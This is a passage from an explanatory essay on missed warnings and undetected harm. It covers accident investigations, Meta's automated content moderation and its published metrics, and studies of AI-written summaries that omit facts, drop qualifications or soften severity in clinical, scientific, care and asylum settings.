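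Hindsight can also distort judgments about missed warnings. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely beforehand than people who did not know. The Royal Majesty's second officer could have taken the yellow light, which now looks like a clear warning, as confirmation that he was on course, because the buoys in the shipping lane also had flashing yellow lights. His failure to act on the high red lights is harder to excuse. The NTSB judged it reasonable that he had not responded when fishing boats radioed a cruise ship nearly two hours before the grounding, because the position they gave was about 17 miles from where he thought he was.

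A missing alarm may also matter less than it seems, because people might not have acted on it. At Guam, the controller would have had to notice the warning and pass it on, and the crew would have had to climb in time. If each of these three steps had an 80 percent chance of success, the warning would have had about a 50 percent chance of saving the aircraft. The Air France crew did not recover while their warning was sounding, and the Spanair crew did not respond correctly to a stall warning after take-off.

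Accident reports do not record the needless alarms that an inhibition prevented. In the NTSB simulations, allowing ACAS Xa to give resolution advisories down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90 percent. But those simulations used the circumstances of the accident, in which an instruction to manoeuvre was needed, so they do not show how many crews would receive needless instructions just before landing, or what would happen to those crews. The investigators therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower altitude limits, and to require them only if they proved safe.

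Lower limits could save lives or lead to more deaths. Suppose they prevented one collision in 20 years but caused 20,000 unnecessary manoeuvres close to the ground. They would save lives only if fewer than one in 20,000 of those manoeuvres ended in an equally deadly accident.

These accidents are also not fully independent support for the laboratory findings. The NTSB cited the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues on complacency and a chapter by Mosier and Skitka on automation bias to explain why the Royal Majesty's officers overlooked so much. The investigators' interpretation fits the theory partly because they started from it. The officers' trust in the GPS is an inference from testimony they gave after the ship had run aground, whereas the silent alarm, the unread screen and the copied coordinates are facts about the voyage.

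## Content moderation: what platform records show about harm no reviewer sees

A social media company may never learn of its failures, whereas accident investigators start from a known failure and work back to the missing warning. When the company's software clears a harmful post, thousands of users may see it while the company's reviewers do not, and the company has nothing to investigate unless somebody complains. Outsiders learn about these misses mostly from statistics that the companies publish about themselves. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published such statistics since 2018.

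### One post's route to a reviewer

Suppose someone advertises illegal pills on Facebook with a photograph of a sweet jar, a row of emoji and a price. The software first checks whether the post matches anything the company has already removed. According to Meta (2022), its technology acts on new content that matches or nearly matches known violating content, and can do this millions of times. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Common Automation Models* adds that a match can either be removed automatically or go to a reviewer for confirmation. This check can catch a photograph already removed from other sellers' posts, but it misses this one because the seller took a new photograph.

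Next, a *classifier*, a model trained on labelled examples, predicts whether the post breaks a rule. Separate software then decides whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, send it to a reviewer or leave it alone. Suppose this software deletes posts that the classifier scores above 95 out of 100, sends those scoring between 60 and 95 to reviewers, and leaves the rest alone. If few of the classifier's training examples used these emoji, the advertisement may score 40. It then stays up, and no reviewer sees it.

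Meta deliberately keeps the threshold for automatic removal high. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Meta, 2021) explains that a lower threshold would also remove posts by people describing or condemning hate speech. The high threshold leaves reviewers more posts to judge but doesn't hide any from them.

If the advertisement scores 70, it joins the reviewers' queue. Meta orders the queue by how severe the harm could be, how quickly the content is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules (Meta, 2024). Drug sales are serious, but this post has 40 viewers and a middling score. Suppose it ranks 22,000th on a day when reviewers get through 20,000 posts. The next day it is ranked against new posts, many of them spreading faster, so it may never be reviewed, though the company could still count it as sent for review.

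Meta has since started using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to take posts out of review queues when it is highly confident that they break no rule, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). This leaves reviewers more time for likelier violations. The announcement did not include an error rate for the models.

Users can also report posts, but a report does not guarantee that a person will look. Reported posts go into the same ranking as posts that software has detected, according to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020). Meta says that if its software can analyse a reported post, it will decide automatically whether to act on it. In 2023 Facebook told some users that, because of a high volume of reports, "we weren't able to review your report this time", according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). The pill advertisement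 probably won't even be reported, since most people who see it want to buy pills.

Meta's cross-check programme gives posts by prominent people extra review before removal. The Trust & Safety Professional Association describes a concern that this delayed some takedowns and meant some violating posts were not prioritised for any review.

Appeals mostly correct wrongful removals rather than missed harm. A seller whose advertisement should have been removed has no reason to appeal when Meta leaves it up. The EU's Digital Services Act also lets people who report a post contest a decision to leave it up. This can correct a wrongful dismissal by software, but only if someone reported the post in the first place.

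In the terms used earlier, the advertisement is a withheld case for the reviewer even though the public can see it. Users who report what the software missed supply a small h₀ from outside the company. The company trains its technology on reviewers' decisions, so a post that never reaches a reviewer provides no decision to train on, and the software may go on missing similar posts.

### The Christchurch video

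On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) gives the company's account of why its systems did not catch the video.

Facebook's classifiers did not flag the video of the attack. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, explained that they needed thousands of examples to learn from, and such events are rare. He added that more sensitive classifiers might flag thousands of live-streamed video games that looked similar, and reviewers could then miss real attacks.

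Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast live, and none of them reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the video started and 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook sped up its review of reports about live videos, but it did the same for recently live videos only when the user reported them for suicide. This user had chosen another reason, so the report followed a different procedure. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then, the video had about 4,000 views.

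Once the company had a copy to match against, its software was much more useful. In the first 24 hours, the software blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload, and Facebook removed about 300,000 more after people had posted them. Many of the later copies escaped because users had filmed their screens or edited the video. Facebook blocked over 800 visually distinct versions and also began matching the soundtrack. It stopped about 80 percent of the copies it found that day before anyone could see them, but this percentage leaves out any copies it didn't find.

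Rosen's explanation of the classifier's failure is plausible, but outsiders could not test it. The handling of the report is easier to judge. Facebook had set its rule for urgent reports in advance, with suicide in mind, and a more attentive reviewer could not have changed it.

### Why platforms filter

People on Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers in 2019. To check even 200 billion pieces in a quarter, that many reviewers would each have to judge about five a second, eight hours a day, every day.

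Reviewing only what users report would be a poor substitute. Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, and Meta says they often spent too much of it on minor or clearly harmless posts.

Filtering can also protect reviewers. HuffPost Greece's *Meta* reports that former moderators in Kenya, who worked for outside contractors, described post-traumatic stress after reviewing extremely graphic material for as little as $1.50 an hour. Meta (2026) lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the work AI should take over.

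How much this helps depends on which posts the software handles. Automatically removing near-certain violations spares people some of the worst material. Taking harmless posts out of the queue has the opposite effect, because the remaining posts are more likely to be disturbing. A reviewer who used to see a holiday photograph between two violent videos may now see the videos back to back.

### What the published figures measure

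Meta has long publicised its *proactive rate*, the share of the content it acted on that it found before users reported it. If it acted on 1,000 posts and found 950 of them before users reported them, the rate is 95 percent. The rate would still be 95 percent if 9,000 other violating posts stayed up because nobody found them.

The rate can even rise when moderation gets worse. In each row of this invented example, 10,000 posts break the rules:

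| Situation | Found by the platform first | Removed after a user's report | Never found | Proactive rate | Share of violating posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 950 | 50 | 9,000 | 95% | 10% |
| Reporting becomes harder | 950 | 10 | 9,040 | 99% | 9.6% |
| Detection and reporting both improve | 1,900 | 200 | 7,900 | 90% | 21% |

Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) acknowledges that the metric leaves out violations Meta missed, and gives other reasons for caution. If spammers shared 10 million posts with the same malicious link and Meta caught them before users reported them, the rate would rise during the attack. If a user reports a whole Page and the reviewer finds a violating post on it, that post counts as proactively found unless someone had reported it specifically.

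Meta still uses the figure as evidence of success. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that it had removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them. Nobody can work out from these numbers how many scam advertisements it left up.

The blind spot caused a public dispute in 2021. Meta's proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6 percent to over 97 percent. But Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* reported that documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee, included an estimate by Facebook's own researchers that the company was dealing with only a few percent of hate speech. Both figures could have been right, because the proactive rate is the share of removed hate speech that the company found without users' help, and it leaves out any hate speech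 that was never removed.

Meta replied that critics were misconstruing the proactive rate, and pointed to a large fall in *prevalence*, which it defines as the share of all views that are views of violating content. This measure counts views instead of posts. Meta samples the content people have seen and labels how much of it violates its rules, according to its *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019). A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. In Meta's example, a prevalence of 0.20 percent means that 20 of every 10,000 views were of violating content.

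Prevalence is a much better measure of misses, because the sample includes posts that the software cleared. But it combines several kinds of failure. Meta lists four reasons why people see harmful content: they saw it before anyone detected or reported it, they saw it while it waited for review, a reviewer or the software made a mistake, or nobody ever detected or reported it. The same 20 views could come from posts that reviewers removed an hour late or from posts that never reached them. Calculating the filter's sensitivity from prevalence therefore requires further data.

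Counting views makes sense if harm grows with the audience, but it gives little weight to material that greatly harms a few people. The pill advertisement adds 40 views to the count, and a threat that only its target reads adds one. For very rare violations, Meta often finds too few examples in its samples to give more than an upper limit.

The estimate also depends on the people who label the sample. Measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook rose in 2024 because Meta had improved its labellers' training, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). In late 2025 the figure for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, and Meta attributed this apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow. If that is right, and the newer labels are more accurate, the earlier labellers had missed about a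 third of the violations in the sample.

Some violations are hard to recognise from the post alone, such as a nickname that may be a cruel joke only its target understands. Engadget noted in 2021 that the bullying figure covered only some bullying because automated systems cannot always identify it.

### Narrower detection since January 2025

According to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in January 2025 that the company's filters, which had scanned for any policy violation, would concentrate on illegal and highly severe material. For lesser violations, Meta would wait until somebody reported a problem. Meta would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that, as a result, "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

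In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day and estimated that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes. To reduce these mistakes, it switched off some automated systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review. Meta reported that by the end of March 2025 it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it put the reduction at more than 75 percent.

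A company that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement doesn't improve, as Social Media Today pointed out. *Precision*, the share of removals that were correct, accounts for the change in volume. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates this share from samples of content it has acted on, so the measure covers wrongful removals but not violating content that Meta missed. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram.

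These numbers allow an estimate of how much less Meta was removing. If between one and two removals in ten had been mistakes before, and one in ten was still a mistake after the number of mistakes had fallen by 75 percent, total removals would have fallen by between half and three-quarters. The estimate is rough because it mixes American and worldwide figures from different months. It fits with the Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, which found in Meta's own data that Facebook's removals of hate speech had fallen by 79 percent.

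The Institute, an Australian charity, thinks this discredits the prevalence figure, which hardly changed. It argues that either Meta had been removing huge amounts of hate speech that users would never have seen, or the metric does not capture the harm.

The first possibility is more plausible than the Institute implies. Views are very unevenly distributed, so a filter could remove many posts that almost nobody would have read. Some removals were also mistakes, and others may have come after the posts had already received most of their views. The second possibility is also real. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, points out that the January changes affected how Meta assesses violations such as hate speech. If labellers apply a narrower definition, measured prevalence can stay level while users see more of what the old rules prohibited.

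Figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook changed much more. The last two rows come from Meta's March 2026 announcement and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Quarter | Violating views per 10,000 | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 6–7 | |
| Early 2025 | about 9 | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce enforcement mistakes |
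| Third quarter of 2025 | 19–20 | Largely better reviewer training and new workflows, which affect labelling |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 15–16 | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 20–21 | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months. The narrower detection probably caused some of the increase. Meta named the effort to reduce mistakes as one cause of the first rise, and credited adjustments to its detection technology with cutting the figure by about a fifth in a single quarter. But detection can't be blamed for all of the increase, because Meta changed how it labelled the samples partway through and the supply of violent material also varies with the news. If Meta's current reviewers relabelled a sample from late 2024, the results would show how much of the increase came from labelling.

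### AI takes over more of the review

By late 2025 Meta was planning to reduce human review as well. It said that newer language models would need less human review in areas they could easily cover, leaving people the most sensitive and difficult work. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside contractors. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where a model has consistently outperformed existing systems in tests, and to keep people in charge of decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts.

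Meta seems to have switched quickly from human reviewers to language models. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the models had replaced people for about half of review requests and that Meta planned to exceed 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. One insider thought the company had too little oversight for such a fast change.

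Some of Meta's results indicate how much the old arrangement missed. One new system found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, and Meta says no existing review team had caught them. Another caught twice as many violating sexual solicitations as review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. In a third example, the AI recognised an account takeover from three signs that would each look harmless to a reviewer on their own: a new location, a changed password and an edited profile. So handing cases to AI can catch harm that reviewers miss, as well as cause new misses. These results don't show how many scams both the old and new systems overlook.

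The same difficulty affects Meta's broader claim, reported by The Decoder, that its models make 13 percent fewer errors than people and find 10 percent more actual violations. If reviewers had found 60 of every 100 violations in the test, the models would find 66 and miss 34, but if reviewers had found 90, the models would find 99 and miss 1. A test built from the review queue would also contain nothing that the earlier software had kept out of the queue.

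Employees who spoke to the *Guardian* described a less orderly change, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). They said that some "skeleton teams" had half their former staff and that the AI misunderstood nuance, particularly outside English. They mainly complained that harmless posts were being removed, so their accounts are weak evidence about harmful posts that the system misses. Meta disputed that its system was dysfunctional.

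Meta is also beginning to use AI to measure violations in the content its AI moderates. It said in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI in estimating prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Software draws a daily sample that favours widely seen and risky content, an LLM labels the sample, and the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling. The developers check the LLM against a "gold set" of examples with trusted labels.

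Labelling posts with a model makes frequent measurement practical, but the labelling model may share a weakness with the enforcing model. If both classify the emoji in the pill advertisement as a joke, the enforcing model leaves the post up, the labelling model marks it harmless, and measured prevalence stays low. The gold set guards against this only if it includes such posts.

### Languages

According to Meta, the newer systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas earlier coverage was around 80 languages. Because the 98 percent figure counts speakers, it may include people who post in a neglected language but also speak a well-covered one. It also doesn't show how accurate the systems are in each language.

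A model that learns from past reviewers' decisions will have fewer examples from markets where the company employed fewer reviewers. Reviewer capacity varies. In a case before Meta's Oversight Board, which hears disputes about the company's decisions, Meta had removed a news outlet's post and its software had selected the post for a second review. No reviewer got to it, according to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, partly "due to the capacity allocated to the market" and partly because other posts ranked higher. The same shortage could also keep a harmful post in that market waiting for review.

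A worldwide average can hide a large gap between languages. Suppose violating content accounts for 0.10 percent of views in most languages, but 1 percent in a neglected language that makes up one view in a hundred. The overall prevalence is 0.109 percent, so a company could accurately publish a range of 0.10 to 0.11 percent even though speakers of the neglected language see ten times as much harmful content as everyone else.

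### Checks by outsiders

The Digital Services Act requires more detail than Meta gives in its voluntary reports. Platforms must describe their automated moderation and give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error, and the largest platforms must break down accuracy and moderation staff by official EU language. Meta (2025) published Facebook's report for January to June 2025 under these rules. Such reports help expose gaps in staffing, but an error rate for automated removals, like precision, leaves out the harmful content that automation missed.

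Independent checks can also leave this question open. Meta's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) says outside academics found Facebook's method of auditing its reviewers' accuracy well designed "if executed as described". Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) accompanied an assessment by the accountants EY of how the company prepared and calculated its metrics. Such an assessment can establish that Meta correctly divided 950 by 1,000, but not how many violating posts were missing from the 1,000. The Act now requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Those audits test whether a company has met its legal duties, and a company can meet a duty to report without knowing its miss rate.

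A more direct test is to submit material that breaks the rules and see whether the platform catches it. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements to Facebook containing hate speech against the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar. Facebook approved all eight, and the group withdrew them before anyone could see them. The result was good evidence of a serious gap at that time. It doesn't establish a general miss rate, because the sample was small, advertisements go through their own review, and Meta has since replaced much of its software.

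Repeating such tests in many languages would show where the current models fail, though researchers can't ethically publish the worst material to see how long it stays up. They also can't tell from outside whether a post stayed up because it failed to match, scored too low or sat unread in a queue. The Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. With a post's score and queue history, they could identify the cause.

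## Evaluations of AI summaries that leave out what a decision needs

An AI summary lets a case through to the reader but removes some of its facts. Someone who reads a summary of a 50-page interview knows that the interview exists, and can often open it, but does not know what the software left out. By contrast, a content moderator who never receives a post has no reason to think it exists.

Suppose a hospital doctor has to decide whether an 82-year-old woman can go home today. The AI summary of her notes reads: "She lives with her son, who cooks and manages her medicines. On Tuesday she walked ten metres with a frame. She is sometimes unsettled at night." All of this is true, and the doctor sends her home. But the notes also record that her son leaves on Friday for three weeks abroad, that two physiotherapists held her up while she walked, and that she fell out of bed four times last week.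 A doctor who had read the full notes would have kept her in hospital or found somebody to stay with her.

The son's trip is a *missing fact*. The physiotherapists example is a *missing qualification*, since the summary kept a claim and dropped the condition that limits it. Describing four falls as "unsettled" is *softened severity*, in which the summary still mentions the topic but the reader can't tell how serious it is.

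An omission is harmful if a competent reader who knew the missing material would have decided differently or asked something before deciding. This depends on the decision, since a pharmacist checking the woman's tablets for interactions could safely use the same summary. It also depends on the other facts, because the son's trip would matter much less if she could walk unaided and slept through the night. Researchers who evaluate summaries use "omission" for the dropped fact. The doctor's resulting failure to act on the falls is the omission error.

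### Counting what isn't there

To count omissions, reviewers list the important facts in the source, check whether each appears in the summary, and grade the harm its absence could do. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, did this for notes that GPT-4 (version 32k-0613) wrote from transcripts of mock GP consultations. The team, from a company that sells note-writing software, used 25 consultations and 18 set-ups, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

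The published rates are 3.45 percent for omissions and 1.47 percent for hallucinations, meaning statements the model invented. This makes omissions look a little over twice as common. But the omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, while the hallucination rate is a share of the 12,999 sentences in the notes. Counted per note, omissions were nine times as common:

| | Omissions | Invented statements |
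|---|---|---|
| Total in 450 notes | 1,712 | 191 |
| Average per note | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Share that reviewers graded major | 17% | 44% |
| Major errors per note | 0.64 | 0.19 |

Invented statements were more likely than omissions to be dangerous, but the average note had more than three times as many major omissions as major invented statements.

Commercial products show the same pattern. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the doctor's note. Omissions made up 83.8 percent of the errors, and the median number per consultation ranged from one to six across the products. Four doctors rated the severity of each error. Only 5.3 percent of omissions reached the top two grades, "very relevant" and "fatal", compared with 18.8 percent of invented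 statements, but omissions still made up 60 percent of the errors in those grades.

The scribes dropped details such as family history, smoking and medication. Each product wrote summaries of roughly the same length for 5-minute and 11-minute consultations, so a summary probably omits more when the patient has more to tell. Asking for longer summaries may not fix this, because length did not predict how many errors a summary contained.

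All such counts depend heavily on the list of facts that notes are checked against. Asgari and colleagues quote an earlier estimate by Moramarco and colleagues that doctors' notes contain four omissions on average. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 53 doctors' notes from PriMock, the collection of mock consultations that Moramarco and colleagues had also used, and counted 574 missing facts, almost 11 per note. Fox and colleagues probably listed more facts, including many that a doctor would reasonably leave out of a short note. In another test, they had a program list about 62 facts per consultation and flag any note that did not fully cover them. The program flagged nearly 99 percent of the notes they had prepared to be complete.

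Judging importance is also difficult. Fox and colleagues asked two leading AI models to grade how much the same details mattered. The models' agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66. Even deciding whether a summary includes a fact requires judgement. In *OmitEHR* (2026), Lin, Welch and colleagues had two hospital clinicians decide whether a summary reflected sentences from patients' records, and the clinicians' agreement was 0.65.

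Most researchers have not graded harm. A review of 30 studies of medical summaries found only one that analysed the risk to patients, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting this kind of research. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (2026), Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues try to make such grading routine by adapting FMECA, an engineering method for ranking the ways a system can fail, to AI-written clinical text.

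### Lost qualifications

A summary can include every finding in a source and still mislead by leaving out the limits on those findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and medical articles. Ten models wrote the summaries, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They called a conclusion generalised if it described a whole group without giving a quantity, stated a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

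In one abstract, researchers reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for them, but omitted the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

Of 100 original medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and barely changed for the older Claude 2. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion overall. The number rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

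Expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, were not significantly broader than the articles they described. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of the same articles as in the expert summaries. The experts wrote for other doctors, though, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

These figures probably overstate the harm. The coding counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a lost qualification, but few doctors would prescribe differently because of the tense. Losing the dose or the length of the trial is much more serious. A breakdown of how often the models dropped each of these would be more useful to a doctor than the total.

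### Softened severity

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, detected omissions without first listing the important facts. He took care records for 617 older people in London, made a male and a female version of each, and had four models summarise both. The two versions differed only in the person's sex, so any consistent difference between the summaries came from the model.

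Google's Gemma, a small 2024 model, tended to describe men's needs more bluntly. In one pair of summaries, Gemma wrote that a man went into hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. For a woman with the identical record, it wrote that she had a fall and "subsequent health complications". Gemma used "unable" 373 times about men and 276 times about women, and "complex" 167 times about men and 105 times about women. Meta's Llama 3, of similar size and age, showed no significant differences between men and women.

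Gemma's summaries differed mainly because they omitted illnesses for the women, not because they invented illnesses for the men. Rickman searched all four models' summaries for diagnoses that did not appear in the source and found only 18 cases.

The average gap was modest, with Gemma's summaries containing about 5 percent more physical health terms for men than for women. The published pairs are illustrations, not typical cases. No care manager made decisions from these summaries, so an effect on anyone's care is plausible but untested. The method also detects only unequal omissions, so it would not flag a model that reduced everybody's falls to "health complications".

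### A pilot with asylum caseworkers

A fact missing from a summary does no harm if the reader finds it in the source. The best evidence here on what readers do comes from the British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which describes a tool that summarises asylum interviews. According to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, the tool uses a model based on GPT-4. Caseworkers use the interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, to decide whether someone may stay in the country.

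In two eight-week phases in 2024, some caseworkers had the summaries and a smaller group worked without them. Those with summaries reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32 percent. Reviewers then checked a sample of decisions from each group and found similar quality.

This is weak evidence that omissions did no harm. Specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or had missing information, so caseworkers never saw the summaries the specialists considered faulty. The Home Office also does not report how many decisions were sampled, and a small sample could easily miss a few wrong refusals. The 9 percent includes inaccurate summaries as well as incomplete ones, so it is not an omission rate.

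Interviewed caseworkers said the summary had not influenced their decisions, but people are often poor judges of this, and the caseworkers probably saved the 23 minutes by reading less of the transcript. Skipping parts of it carried little risk if they used the summary to refresh their memory of an interview they already knew well. But if they used the summary to choose which pages to read, they were also less likely to find facts in the transcript that the summary had left out.

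Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey after the first phase, and the Home Office discarded the six responses from the second. Of the 26, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it gave the right amount of information. About six of the 26 were not fully confident in the summary. Byline Times (2025) repeats a report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it gave them incorrect information.

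The government relies on caseworkers to make up for what the tool leaves out. In April 2026, an MP asked how the Home Office would prevent summaries with missing information from reaching caseworkers. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) records the minister's reply that the tool was designed with a "human in the loop" and that caseworkers could not use it to decide a claim. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law service, argues that the tools go beyond indexing existing material by creating new text that can "funnel, filter" what the caseworker considers. Both descriptions are accurate, because the caseworker makes the decision but can correct an omission only by reading the part of the transcript that the summary left out.

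Researchers could measure the effect on decisions by removing one decisive fact from some summaries, randomly assigning caseworkers to read either a summary or the full transcript, and logging which transcript passages the summary readers opened. They could use closed or invented cases to avoid putting real applicants at risk.

A reader who has only the summary may notice an invented statement because it seems implausible, but has no similar clue that a fact is missing. It is less clear whether omissions are also harder to find when people check the source. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted mistakes. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors, even though a message to a patient is much shorter than an asylum interview.

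### Newer models and human summaries

Omissions remain common in 2026 evaluations. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, write summaries of 25 hospital stays. Their software then suggested up to ten missing facts for each summary, and two clinicians judged whether each fact belonged in it. On average, each summary had 5.6 omissions confirmed by at least one clinician. Fox and colleagues report an audit of three AI scribes already in use, which produced 565 notes from the same 142 consultations. Of these notes, 31 percent had at least one confirmed failure, most often allergy or medication information that was missing or wrong.

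The number of omissions found still depends heavily on how evaluators look for them. Lin and colleagues cite another 2026 evaluation, in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions in 147 AI summaries of patients' charts, or about 0.3 per summary. That is one-eighteenth of the rate in Lin and colleagues' own study. Different records and models may explain some of the gap, but it is also much easier to recognise a missing fact when software points it out than to think of it unaided. Each suggestion in Lin and colleagues' study also came with an AI-written explanation of the background, which might have persuaded a clinician to agree.

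These studies therefore can't show whether omission rates have fallen. They also can't show whether omissions are a growing share of errors, as they might be if newer models have reduced hallucinations faster. In an earlier evaluation of GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits, 47 percent contained omissions and 42 percent contained hallucinations, while the clinicians who reviewed the chart summaries flagged 46 omissions and only five hallucinations. But the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, which an early version of GPT-4 wrote, also had about nine omissions for every hallucination. Researchers could settle both questions with little effort by having a current model summarise the same 25 mock consultations and asking doctors to apply the same rules.

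Improvement isn't automatic, either. Among the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, most of the newer ones dropped more qualifications than their predecessors.

Comparisons between AI and human summaries have had mixed results. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared AI-written and doctor-written versions of the notes used when transferring a patient to another team. Reviewers gave the AI's notes 4.00 out of 5 for completeness and the doctors' notes 4.16. The gap was wider for patient safety, at 4.06 against 4.50. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a more favourable study, in which AI summaries of radiology reports and clinical records were as good as those of medical experts in 45 percent of comparisons and better in 36 percent.

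Average harm can also be low when a few omissions are dangerous. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covered 100 visits and found that individual errors had little potential for harm on average. That average would hardly change if one of the 100 summaries had left out a severe allergy.

Without an AI summary, often nobody reads the whole file. Rickman points out that care records can span decades, and that people have come to avoidable harm because staff did not know what was in them. A social worker with ten minutes may learn more from a summary that omits four facts than from the last three pages of the file. Most evaluations compare the summary with the whole source, but measuring this benefit requires comparing it with what she would have read otherwise.

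### Links, required fields and stated questions

Several caseworkers in the asylum pilot complained that the summary did not show where in the transcript its statements came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple. Links to the source can recover a lost qualification or the true severity of a problem if the reader clicks on them. In the hospital example, a link from "walked ten metres" would take the doctor to the passage about the physiotherapists, and a link from "unsettled" would lead to the falls. But links do little to recover missing facts, such as the son's trip, because the summary has no sentence about them to link from.

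A required field deals with missing facts more directly. If the summary must include a line for allergies, and the model writes "not mentioned" when it finds none, the reader can see the gap and ask. In the first prompt of this kind that Asgari and colleagues tested, the model had to fill in every field or write "not mentioned", but its 25 notes still contained 61 major omissions and 130 minor ones. After three rounds of changes, the notes had no major omissions and 54 minor ones. The changes included instructions to be highly detailed, to preserve quantities and to record important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever.

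So the fields alone were not enough, and the more specific instructions probably accounted for much of the improvement. The final result works out to 2.2 omissions per note, compared with the estimate of four in notes written by doctors. But different people counted the omissions in each case, and the team refined its prompts on the same 25 consultations it used for scoring, so the prompts would probably do worse on new consultations. A form also protects only against the gaps its designer anticipated. A field for who will be at home over the next two weeks would catch the son's trip, but a field for whether the patient lives alone would not.

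A user could instead ask for a summary that answers a stated question, such as "Can she safely go home today?" Unlike a general request, this specifies the decision the summary must support. Experiments by Asgari and colleagues give some reason to think that specific instructions help, while Peters and Chin-Yee found that a general demand for accuracy can backfire. Neither result shows how well a question would work. A narrow question could also cause new omissions. The model might leave out a shadow on the woman's chest X-ray because it doesn't affect today's discharge, and then nobody would follow it up.

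Omissions increased when the model had to extract a list of facts first and then write the note from that list. Compared with a structured prompt without this step, major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and minor ones from 114 to 188. A likely reason is that the second step worked from the list, so it could drop more facts but could not recover any the list had missed.

### A second model that looks for gaps

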